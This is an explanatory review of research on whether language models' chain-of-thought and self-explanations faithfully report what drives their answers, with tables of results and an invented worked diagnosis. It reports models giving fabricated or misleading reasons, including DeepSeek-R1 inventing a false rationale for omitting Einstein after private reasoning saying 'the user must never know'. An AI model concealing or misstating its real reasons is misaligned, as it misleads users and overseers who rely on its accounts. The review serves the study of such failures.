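To exclude occasional slips, this study counts a pair of questions as a contradiction only if the model's accuracy on the two differs by at least 50 percentage points. The model must also lean towards "Yes" or "No" across the whole group of similar questions, and the lean must favour the wrong answer to the question it does worse on. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13.5 percent of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on only two pairs (0.04 percent). Giving Claude a much larger budget raised its rate slightly. It made up reasons for answers to some questions that it had declined for lack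 of information when it had the shorter budget.

These low rates are encouraging, but they reflect only biases strong enough to produce contradictory answers. If a model is biased towards "No" but has also learned the facts, it will answer both questions correctly, and the test can't measure how much the bias contributed.

The contradictions might also arise because rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls, so that its stated reasoning really does lead to a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out, but they think it explains only part of the pattern, because models often kept the facts the same for one question and altered them for the other, for instance by giving a film a different release date. They could also partly detect the bias in a model's internal state before it had written any reasoning.

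### Inserting a reason and asking about it

Hints and reversed questions reveal causes that are missing from the reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead inserted a cause into the reasoning, then asked the model to explain the result.

They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for which the models almost always included one particular item, such as Einstein. They then inserted text at the start of the model's reasoning, written as if by the model, that gave a decision to leave that item out and a reason for it. The reason was either plausible (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name) or extreme (Einstein was human, and the model hated humans). The model continued from there and wrote its list, and they then asked it why it hadn't mentioned the item. An answer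 counted as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. The results are percentages.

| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that still included the item | Explanations that disclosed the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1 | 70.9 |
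| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9 | 14.2 |

Without the insertion, more than 99 percent of lists included the item. The written reasoning therefore influenced these answers, but the later explanations did not report it. Instead, the models often gave unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover many fields. One response from DeepSeek-R1 claimed that Einstein's main work came too early to count, although it dates from 1905 to 1915, which is in the 20th century. The model's private reasoning before that response referred to the inserted motive and included the line "the user must never know".

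Two details of the design may make the models look worse than they are. The sample prompts include a statement that the reasoning is private and that users can't see it without the model's permission, so the models may sometimes have stayed silent out of obedience. Hao and colleagues also report asking the follow-up question in all 30,000 runs with an insertion, even when the item was still on the list and there was nothing to disclose. If none of the runs with nothing to disclose counted as disclosure, counting only actual omissions raises DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate for plausible reasons from 35 to about 63 percent. The rate for extreme reasons rises only from 5 to 7 percent, so the finding that the model rarely discloses them holds up.

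### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) dispute what the hint experiments measure. They argue that a few sentences can't record everything in a computation spread across a whole network, so reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

They first reproduced the usual result. With three small models, three kinds of hint and three sets of questions, the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80 percent of the cases where a model switched its answer. They then tested that reasoning in other ways.

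One test replaced the model's reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many of the settings, and in up to 60 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. Another test used further training to remove individual reasoning steps from the model's knowledge. This changed Llama 3.2 3B's answer in at least half of the cases where the test applied.

They also sampled the reasoning many times. If a hint is missing only because each explanation is selective, it should appear in some samples. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50 percent for the other two models. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a one-in-seven chance per sample is enough to reach about 90 percent over 16 samples, and an investigator normally reads only one justification. For the other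 two kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the measure can distinguish incomplete from unfaithful reasoning, but the chance per sample may just have been close to zero.

Their most informative test separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. The hint can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let P be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

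direct effect = P(with the hint, original reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(no hint, reasoning written under the hint) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

The indirect effect was measured by removing the hint from the question but keeping the reasoning it had led to, using only reasoning that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer for every model and set of questions. So the reasoning influenced the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already chosen.

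This is a good reply to the claim that such reasoning is always written after the fact, but it doesn't make the reasoning a correct explanation. In the cosine example, the 0.8 may well have led the model to the answer 4, but the 0.8 came from the user's hint. In Siegel and colleagues' terms, this reasoning is causally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because the answer depends on the text but the text misstates how the model got there.

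The study reports another weakness in its method. The judge model that looked for mentions of the hint had a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent, so it missed most of the real mentions. Repeating the first two tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words didn't change the study's conclusions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also thinks that complete faithfulness is too much to expect. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* recommends treating the chain of thought more as a scratchpad that a model uses for difficult work than as a story about its reasoning. This approach helps an investigator catch a model planning something complicated, but it helps less with a one-word cue like "never", which a model can use without a scratchpad.

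### Omission, fabrication and error

Much of this dispute arises because people use "unfaithful" for different faults. A justification has an omission if the reasons it gives contributed to the label but something else did too. It has a fabrication if it gives a reason that played no part. It has an error if it makes a false claim about the input or the world, or if its argument is faulty.

Errors are independent of the other two faults. The model's account of how it added 36 and 59 is a fabrication but contains no error, because carrying the 1 is a correct way to add. DeepSeek-R1's remark about Einstein's dates is both a fabrication and an error. A model that believes walkers are road traffic, and writes that down, has made only an error. "Fabrication" here doesn't imply an intention to deceive. Nothing in the addition example suggests that the model had any access to its own method.

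A judge with the input and a reference reason can find errors, but it can't detect a fabrication that happens to be correct. Hint experiments can reveal a cause that the model left out, but how often a model mentions the hint doesn't show whether its other reasons are real or invented. If a model switches to C after a hint and argues for C from the facts in the question, those facts may have contributed to the switch or may have come in afterwards. Hao and colleagues could be more confident that they had found fabrications, because the model had included Einstein in its list before the insertion. The wish to cover many fields that it gave as its reason for leaving him out hadn't excluded him then, so it probably wasn't what removed him.

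### How much a good or bad justification reveals

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. A model that used the right reason will usually state it, but a capable model that used a shortcut will often state it too, because the right reason is in the input and is natural to write. A correct justification is therefore weak evidence that the model used the right reason, and it gets weaker as models get better at writing justifications. It was much stronger evidence in the e-SNLI experiment, where the model never saw the premise and so could rarely explain its label correctly.

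A wrong justification is more informative than a convincing one. If a strong model had room to explain itself and still gave the wrong reason, it probably didn't have a firm grasp of the right one. But the error could have several causes. The model may have followed a cue, misread the input, or labelled the item on good grounds and explained it badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the last of these when it rejected a broken simulation because of its invalid output, then blamed the wrong line of code.

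A justification that mentions a hint is also more informative than one that doesn't. A model that doesn't mention the professor may have ignored the hint or followed it. If the model writes that it chose C because the professor did, the investigator has a specific influence to check, though the hint may have made no difference to the answer.

Justifications are still worth collecting, partly because they help observers predict how a model will answer related inputs. If a model gives a wrong reason for a correct answer, an investigator can record a lucky hit immediately, because that verdict depends only on the text. To call it a shortcut, the investigator has to name a suspected cue, remove it and run the model again. A correct reason needs the same test, even if it looks convincing.

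## Testing whether the stated reason drives the label

To test whether a stated reason influenced a model's label, an investigator has to change the input and run the model again. The investigator can remove the evidence the model cited, add something new, or apply an edit the model proposed. The investigator can also measure simulatability, which is whether the justification helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. None of these tests requires access to the model's internals.

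Most models generate text partly at random, so a label can change even when the input doesn't. The investigator should turn this randomness off, or run the unchanged input several times to see how often the label changes by chance.

### Removing the cited evidence

If a label depends on a cited passage, deleting the passage should often change the label. But deleting any text can disturb a model, so the investigator also deletes an equally long passage that the model didn't cite:

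dependence on cited evidence = share of labels that change without the cited text − share that change without equally long uncited text

Suppose that, over 200 claims, deleting the cited sentence changes 120 labels (60%) and deleting another sentence of similar length changes 30 (15%), a difference of 45 percentage points. For the Harlow Bridge claim, deleting the bus sentence leaves only the sentence about people on foot. A model that used the bus sentence should then stop answering "refuted", while a model that relied on the word "never" should keep giving that answer.

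Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, did this with single words. Each model labelled a text and listed the words that mattered most. The researchers then masked those words and asked for the label again. In separate tests, they masked random words, the words people had marked as evidence, or every word. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed when the models identified a medical occupation from a short biography, and when they labelled e-SNLI examples after being fine-tuned on that dataset.

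| Task | Model | Words the model cited | Random words | Words people marked | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Mistral 7B | 19.3 | 5.5 | 44.0 | 100.0 |
| Biographies | Llama 2 7B | 20.6 | 15.9 | 50.5 | 71.0 |
| Biographies | Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 67.6 |
| e-SNLI | Mistral 7B | 16.3 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 68.7 |
| e-SNLI | Llama 2 7B | 33.0 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 |
| e-SNLI | Llama 3 8B | 22.3 | 28.3 | 51.0 | 81.3 |

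On the biographies, masking the cited words changed more labels than masking random ones. On e-SNLI, it changed fewer labels for two of the three models. This may be partly because the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask. In every comparison, masking the words that people marked changed more labels than masking the words the model cited. A large effect may therefore show only that the words matter for the task, as with Brandl and Eberle's masking test.

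The last column is an important control. Before fine-tuning, Mistral kept all its e-SNLI labels when the researchers masked the whole input. Fayyaz and colleagues treat such results as a failure of the test, caused by models that strongly prefer one label. The result still gives an investigator some information. The model may have ignored the evidence, or it may have read the evidence properly and reached the label it gives by default. The removal test can't distinguish these cases, so it works only for labels that differ from the model's answer to an empty input.

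A label can also depend on the cited evidence but stay the same without it, because other evidence supports the same label. In the housing case, removing one of the two grounds for refusal changed nothing. When Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on the biographies, masking the words it cited changed 8.9 percent of labels, down from 19.3 percent before fine-tuning, although masking everything still changed 85 percent. They suggest that the model had learned to use more of the remaining words.

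If deleting the cited text has no effect, an investigator should therefore look for other grounds for the label in the input and delete them together with the cited text. It also helps to delete everything except the cited text. If the model still gives the same label, and that label isn't its default, the cited text alone is enough to produce it.

### Adding something new

An investigator can also insert a word, rather than remove evidence, and see whether the label and the justification both change. Suppose the bus sentence becomes "Buses and lorries supposedly began crossing it that August", and the model changes its label from "refuted" to "undetermined". Its new justification should mention that the report is doubtful. If the justification mentions only that people crossed the bridge on foot, it leaves out what changed the label.

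Atanasova and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. Their full version required a separate editing model for every combination of classifier and dataset. Later researchers, including Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used a simpler version that inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. The result is a rate of omission:

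omission rate = label changes whose new justification leaves out the insertion ÷ all label changes

If 40 of 500 insertions change the label and 28 of those 40 new justifications don't mention the inserted word, the rate is 28/40, or 70 percent. Hint experiments use the same logic, but a hint, unlike most inserted adverbs, points to a particular answer.

This rate ignores the 460 insertions that didn't change the label, although some of them may have come close. It also gives a perfect score to a model that copies the whole input into its justification, because the copy includes every inserted word. In *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), Siegel, Camburu and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids both problems by using the probabilities the model gives to each label:

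impact = ½ × Σ |probability after − probability before|

score = correlation between impact and mention (1 if the justification mentions the insertion, 0 if not)

If an insertion lowers the probability of "refuted" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of "supported" from 0.1 to 0.4, its impact is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. A model scores well if its justifications mention the insertions with a large impact and leave out the others. A model whose justifications mention every insertion gets no credit, because the mentions don't vary with the impact. The investigator needs the label probabilities to run this test, and developers of closed models don't always provide them.

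A good score also doesn't show what drove the original label. Cheah and colleagues, who trained models on a test of this kind, acknowledge that an insertion's visible effect is only a proxy for an internal computation they can't observe. A model might reliably mention words like "supposedly" but fail to mention that it depends on "never", and only a test of "never" would reveal the omission.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that random word insertions often have no effect or produce nonsense. Changing a whole concept instead of a word can also go wrong. When they applied one such method to medical records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's response to such an impossible record is poor evidence of how it labels real patients.

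### Applying the model's own edit

A counterfactual self-explanation, in which the model names an edit that would change its label, has the advantage that the model chooses what to change. The investigator makes the edit and gives the new text to the same model:

flip rate = edits that change the model's label ÷ all edits

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate for ten open models in September 2026. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether one sentence follows from another in e-SNLI items. They then edited each text to reverse their own label. The researchers turned off random sampling, so chance can't explain the changes in labels. The table gives the flip rates, in percent, for the basic prompt.

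| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.7 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 16.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.0 | 94.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.0 | 93.7 |

Across all the settings, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. That trend can't continue, since the largest Qwen models are already near 100 percent. Current models are stronger than these, so they can probably reverse their own labels on such tasks nearly every time.

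Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the model to list the words behind its label and then change only those. The edits usually became smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence. The researchers conclude that this prompt makes the edits less faithful, but their figures only partly support this. The prompt lowered the flip rate of the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, but its flip rate was higher than the basic prompt's in 11 of 20 comparisons and averaged 63 percent, compared with 62 percent for the basic prompt. A third prompt, which kept the original label in the conversation, had the highest average flip rate, at 65 percent. The safer conclusion is that edits can look much more sensible to people without becoming reliably more faithful.

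A flip rate also doesn't measure whether the labels are correct. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, the model wrongly infers that a dog is chasing a ball from the sentence "An animal is running outside". It then changes "animal" to "cat" and reverses its answer, which counts as a success.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, also found that models' counterfactual edits don't always change their labels. They tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. Their remedy is to have the model write several varied edits, try each one, and keep those that work. They also give a formula for the number of tries needed. In the simplest case, where each try succeeds independently with probability p:

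chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently has a 30 percent chance of success, nine tries give a 96 percent chance of at least one success. The edits that pass the check are good evidence of what can change the label. But because they were found by trial and error, they don't show that the model could have identified the right edit without the check.

Even if the model's first edit flips the label, this may reveal little about why the model chose the original label. Kalyvas and colleagues illustrate their prompt with the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", which the model changes to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Almost any competent classifier would change its label after this edit, so the model could write it without knowing how it classifies reviews itself. The edit also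 replaces every critical word at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Asking for a smaller edit would be more informative, but the label would also be more likely to stay the same. A useful control would be to apply edits written by a different model. If those flip the label just as often, a high flip rate is not evidence of self-knowledge.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues ran the largest test of simulatability described here, with 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

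Six of their seven datasets contain records of people, which a model might use to predict whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. For each record, the researchers found another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. This let them test how features combine without inventing impossible patients. The dilemmas have no such real counterparts, so the researchers generated them from templates.

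The model answered a question and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, saw the question and the answer, and predicted how the first model would answer the related question. The predictor then did this again with the explanation. Five predictors did this for every pair, and the researchers compared the results:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

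If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalized gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations have removed 30 percent of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

The gains ranged from 11 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 37 percent for Gemma 3 4B. The table gives the results, as percentages, for some of the models. Its last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

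| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

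Very small models gave less useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, stronger models' explanations were not clearly more useful. The subject mattered more than the model's size or strength. The average gain was 43 percent on the diabetes records and only 6 percent on the driving dilemmas, where the explanations of several small models made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain there was −30 percent.

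Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases. In one of the driving dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this dilemma.

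The 5 to 15 percent figure probably overstates how often explanations mislead. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, so it includes questions they would have got wrong anyway. Each model also answered each question only once, and might have answered some differently on a second try. The researchers estimate that this randomness would limit even a perfect predictor to a gain of 78 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Both limits are far above the measured gains, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

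The predictor also affects the result. When a model's answer stayed the same, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases, and explanations reduced this to 12 to 20 percent. Part of the gain therefore comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect changes. The accuracies that Mayne and colleagues report imply a normalized gain of about 23 percent for the two strongest predictors and 33 to 36 percent for the other three, so gains from studies with different predictors are not comparable.

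### Explanations from another model

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whether or not it describes the model in question. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gains, in percent, for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
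|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

In every family, predictors did better with a model's own explanations than with another model's, by more than chance would explain. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's stressed a mix of pay, position, age and education. The two models then gave different answers to a related question about an employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

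Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of it may come from explanations that repeat hidden reasoning, but the Gemma models, which don't use hidden reasoning, still had a small advantage. However, another model's explanation provided 88 to 95 percent of the gain. Most of the useful information in these explanations is therefore about how a competent model would approach the question, and only a small part is specific to the model that gave the answer.

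### When people do the predicting

The results are much weaker with human observers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no follow-up questions. For each one, the volunteers saw the original question and GPT-4's answer, and made a prediction first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a normalized gain of about 5 percent. With 700 predictions at each stage, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of that increase might come from considering the same question a second time, which could have been measured with a control group that got no explanations. But the explanations didn't improve accuracy enough to justify the extra confidence.

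The volunteers' notes help to explain why. The volunteers did well when an explanation stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but a convincing detail could mislead them when it didn't. One volunteer first predicted GPT-4's answer correctly, then read in the explanation that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

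Hong and Roth also gave the task to two judge models, using explanations from three models. The weaker judge gained about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15. On questions people had answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, so a justification that helps one model predict another may not help a person.

The kind of question probably explains some of the difference from Mayne and colleagues' results. Two patient records can differ only in their listed features, but a follow-up question about general knowledge can bring in new facts. In one case Mayne and colleagues cite, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird, at 2 grams, is heavier than a pea, at 1 gram, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. The explanation can be completely faithful and still not help an observer predict the model's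 answer, because the observer doesn't know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

### Predicting an answer without describing its cause

A justification can predict a model's labels without describing what causes them. Suppose a model labels claims "refuted" because they contain the word "never", but always justifies the label by pointing to a contradiction in the evidence. If nearly every claim with "never" contradicts its evidence, an observer who believes the justification will usually predict the label correctly. The observer will be wrong only on claims that contain "never" but don't contradict the evidence, or that contradict the evidence but don't contain "never".

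The result of a simulatability test depends on which related inputs the investigator chooses. Mayne and colleagues limited this dependence by choosing records that differ in at most two features. But if both features change, an explanation can credit the wrong one and still lead to the right prediction. An investigator who suspects that a particular cue drives the label should change only that cue in some inputs and only the stated reason in others.

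A model's own explanations could also have their small advantage even if the model has no insight into any particular decision. If training led it to weigh length of service heavily, it may also tend to write about length of service. Its explanations would then help predict its labels because they reflect its general habits.

A low gain doesn't prove that a justification is unfaithful. If the observer would have predicted every answer correctly without it, even a faithful justification can't improve the predictions.

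Removing or editing evidence tests causes more directly, because the investigator changes the input. But it shows only that the label depends on the text, not how the model used it. A model might answer "refuted" because the word "lorries" was common in refuted claims during its training. Deleting the bus sentence would change its label, so its justification would appear to pass the test. The investigator could instead replace the sentence with "The council stopped buses and lorries from ever crossing it", which keeps the word "lorries" but makes the claim true. A model that used the sentence's meaning would change its label to "supported", while one that reacted to "lorries" would still answer "refuted".

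Examining a model's internal states can raise doubts about its explanation even when its answer is correct. *NeuroFaith* (2025) compares explanations with what researchers can decode from those states, using questions that require an intermediate fact, such as the name of a film director. In one case, a model answered "Germany" and gave Wim Wenders as the intermediate fact, both correct, but the decoded states contained no trace of him. The researchers call such a model an "explainer parrot". In another case, the decoded states contained the expected film, but the explanation didn't mention it. Decoding can miss information, so a missing name is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

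### Testing the tests

These tests are hard to check, because researchers rarely know a model's real reason. Zaman and Srivastava avoided this problem by editing what models believed. Suppose one copy of a model is edited to believe that Rihanna is a researcher, and another to believe that she is a lawyer. Both answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

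In another of their tasks, a model counts the fruits in a list of three items, a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. The correct answer is two, but a model that classifies the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture also answers two.

A good measure of faithfulness should give the explanation that fits the edited model a higher score than the one that doesn't. The researchers call the share of pairs in which it does so the measure's diagnosticity:

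diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher ÷ all pairs

They tested seven measures on four tasks with two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Four of them measure how altering the chain of thought affects the answer. Another, CC-SHAP, compares each input word's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation. The table gives each measure's lowest and highest diagnosticity across the eight combinations of task and model.

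| Measure | What it does | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | Checks whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changes the answer | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps predict the answer to the same question | 0.005 | 0.077 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | Compares the influence of each input word | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | Compares the influence of each input word | 0.318 | 0.939 |
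| Early answering | Cuts the chain of thought short | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the chain of thought with dots | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | Puts errors into the chain of thought | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the chain of thought | 0.509 | 0.609 |

Zaman and Srivastava compare these figures with 0.5, the score expected from guessing, and no measure was reliably above it. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring significantly better than guessing in five of the eight combinations. Replacing the reasoning with dots scored 0.82 for Qwen on the fact-checking task but only 0.28 for Gemma.

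Ties make the scores near zero look worse than they are. Word insertion and simulatability give yes-or-no verdicts, so two explanations often get the same verdict, which counts as a failure. A yes-or-no measure with random verdicts would score only 0.25, because its two verdicts would match half the time. A score of zero means that the measure never rated the faithful explanation higher, but it may have produced a tie every time. The scores for the four chain-of-thought measures also fell sharply when the researchers used yes-or-no versions of them. For Qwen on fact-checking, the score for replacing the reasoning with dots fell from 0.82 to 0.01. This is good evidence for Siegel and Camburu's argument that a measure should use probabilities.

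The simulatability result doesn't apply to Mayne and colleagues' method either. In Zaman and Srivastava's version, an observer predicts the answer to the same question, and both explanations about Rihanna lead to "No". A related question such as "Is Rihanna a lawyer?" would distinguish the explanations, because the two edited copies should answer it differently. Nobody seems to have tested normalized gain on edited models with related questions.

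The edited models are also an imperfect standard, because an edit may not change the model as intended. The researchers checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the explanation that fit its new belief than to the other one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for a task about capitals and cities. The highest score in the table, 0.939, comes from the capitals task, so it is weak evidence that the measure works.

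Human judgement is another possible standard. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, 2026) compared several measures with human annotators' verdicts on whether reasoning was faithful. When the model's answer was correct, the measures were only modestly good at separating faithful reasoning from reasoning written to fit the answer. They scored 0.63 to 0.67, while a judge model scored 0.83. When the answer was wrong, no measure did detectably better than chance, and the judge scored 0.68.

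This is mildly encouraging for an investigator who wants to test correct labels. But the judge may have scored well because it agrees with people about which reasoning looks faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by reading applies to the annotators too. Angdembay also found that the reasoning a model writes when told to answer first and explain afterward is a poor substitute for the unfaithful reasoning that annotators identify in ordinary output, so a test that works on such staged examples may fail in practice.

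Researchers can also plant a shortcut and train a model to use it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning* (2026) did this with image classifiers, whose explanations highlight parts of the picture. One training method made the classifiers rely less on the planted shortcut but also made their explanations less faithful by the study's measure. So even if a model has stopped using a shortcut, its explanations may not be faithful. A faithful explanation may also describe a shortcut that the model still uses.

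Until there is a better standard, a single measure is weak evidence. Dhaini and colleagues found that two measures can give substantially different results for the same explanations. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) recommends using several measures, because training a model to score well on one may not improve its score on another.

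An investigator can also create a known case by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study on claims in which "never" always goes with "refuted". After confirming with reworded claims that the copy now depends on the word, the investigator runs the chosen test on the copy's justifications. If the test finds nothing wrong with them, it can't be used to clear the original model. Detecting the problem is encouraging but not conclusive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such results depend on how researchers construct the known case, and a test that detects a planted word may still miss a subtler cue.

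## A complete diagnosis worked through with numbers

The fact-checking classifier in this section and all its results are invented. The classifier reads a claim and a short document, labels the claim "supported" or "refuted", quotes its evidence and gives a reason. On 1,000 test claims, it gets 900 labels right. An investigator wants to know how many of those 900 it got right for the right reason. A string search has already confirmed that the quotes appear in the documents.

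### Counting the wrong reasons

A judge model receives each claim, the document, the correct label and the classifier's reason. It marks the reason as sound if it is true to the document and justifies the label.

If the investigator instead accepted only reasons that experts had recorded, they would probably reject many good ones. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) had three models check 84 false claims against the scientific studies they misrepresent. The researchers split each explanation into units, each naming one fallacy in the claim and the grounds for it. Only 19 percent of GPT-5's units matched an expert's, but about 82 percent either matched or gave a different reason that was grounded in the study, relevant and sufficient. The 82 percent may be too high, because the three tested models also judged relevance and sufficiency, and a single researcher checked the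 grounding.

The judge should also get only one question per call. Arunkumar had GPT-6 Luna rate the quality of explanations and measured how well the ratings identified the ones that gave recourse. The AUROC was 0.89 when the prompt asked only about quality and 0.94 when it also asked whether the advice would work, so part of the accuracy of the ratings from the joint prompt came from the other question.

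In the invented test, the judge rejects 180 of the 900 reasons and passes 720. Experts then audit a random 100 of the rejections and a random 100 of the passes, without seeing the verdicts. They confirm 90 of the rejections and find 4 wrong reasons among the passes. Correcting for both kinds of error gives:

share of wrong reasons = 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 21.2%

About 191 of the 900 correct labels are therefore lucky hits, 162 of them among the rejections and 29 among the passes. The uncertainty from the size of the audit is:

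standard error = √(0.2² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 100 + 0.8² × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 100) = 1.68 points

An approximate 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 17.9 to 24.5 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the passes, because each audited pass represents 7.2 items and each audited rejection only 1.8. If the experts had audited 50 rejections and 150 passes and found the same error rates, the interval would have been 18.2 to 24.2 percent. The actual upper end of 24.5 percent is slightly too low, because four bad passes are too few for this formula to work well. The true rate of bad passes could plausibly be from 1 to 10 percent.

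### Removing the cited evidence

The investigator next deletes the cited evidence from each of the 720 items that the judge passed and reruns the classifier. The label changes in 432 of them, or 60 percent. Deleting equally long uncited text from the same items changes 108 labels, or 15 percent. The difference is 45 percentage points, give or take about 4 or 5. As a group, these labels depend more on the cited text than on other text. A classifier that relied only on the wording of the claims would have shown little or no difference.

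But the investigator can't tell from this difference which justifications were faithful. A label that changes when the cited sentence is deleted may be one that would have changed after any deletion. Comparing the two results for each item helps somewhat, because the investigator can then count the labels that changed only when the cited text was missing. There must be between 324 and 432 of them. But a label that stayed the same when one uncited passage was deleted might change when another is, so testing a single item takes several different deletions.

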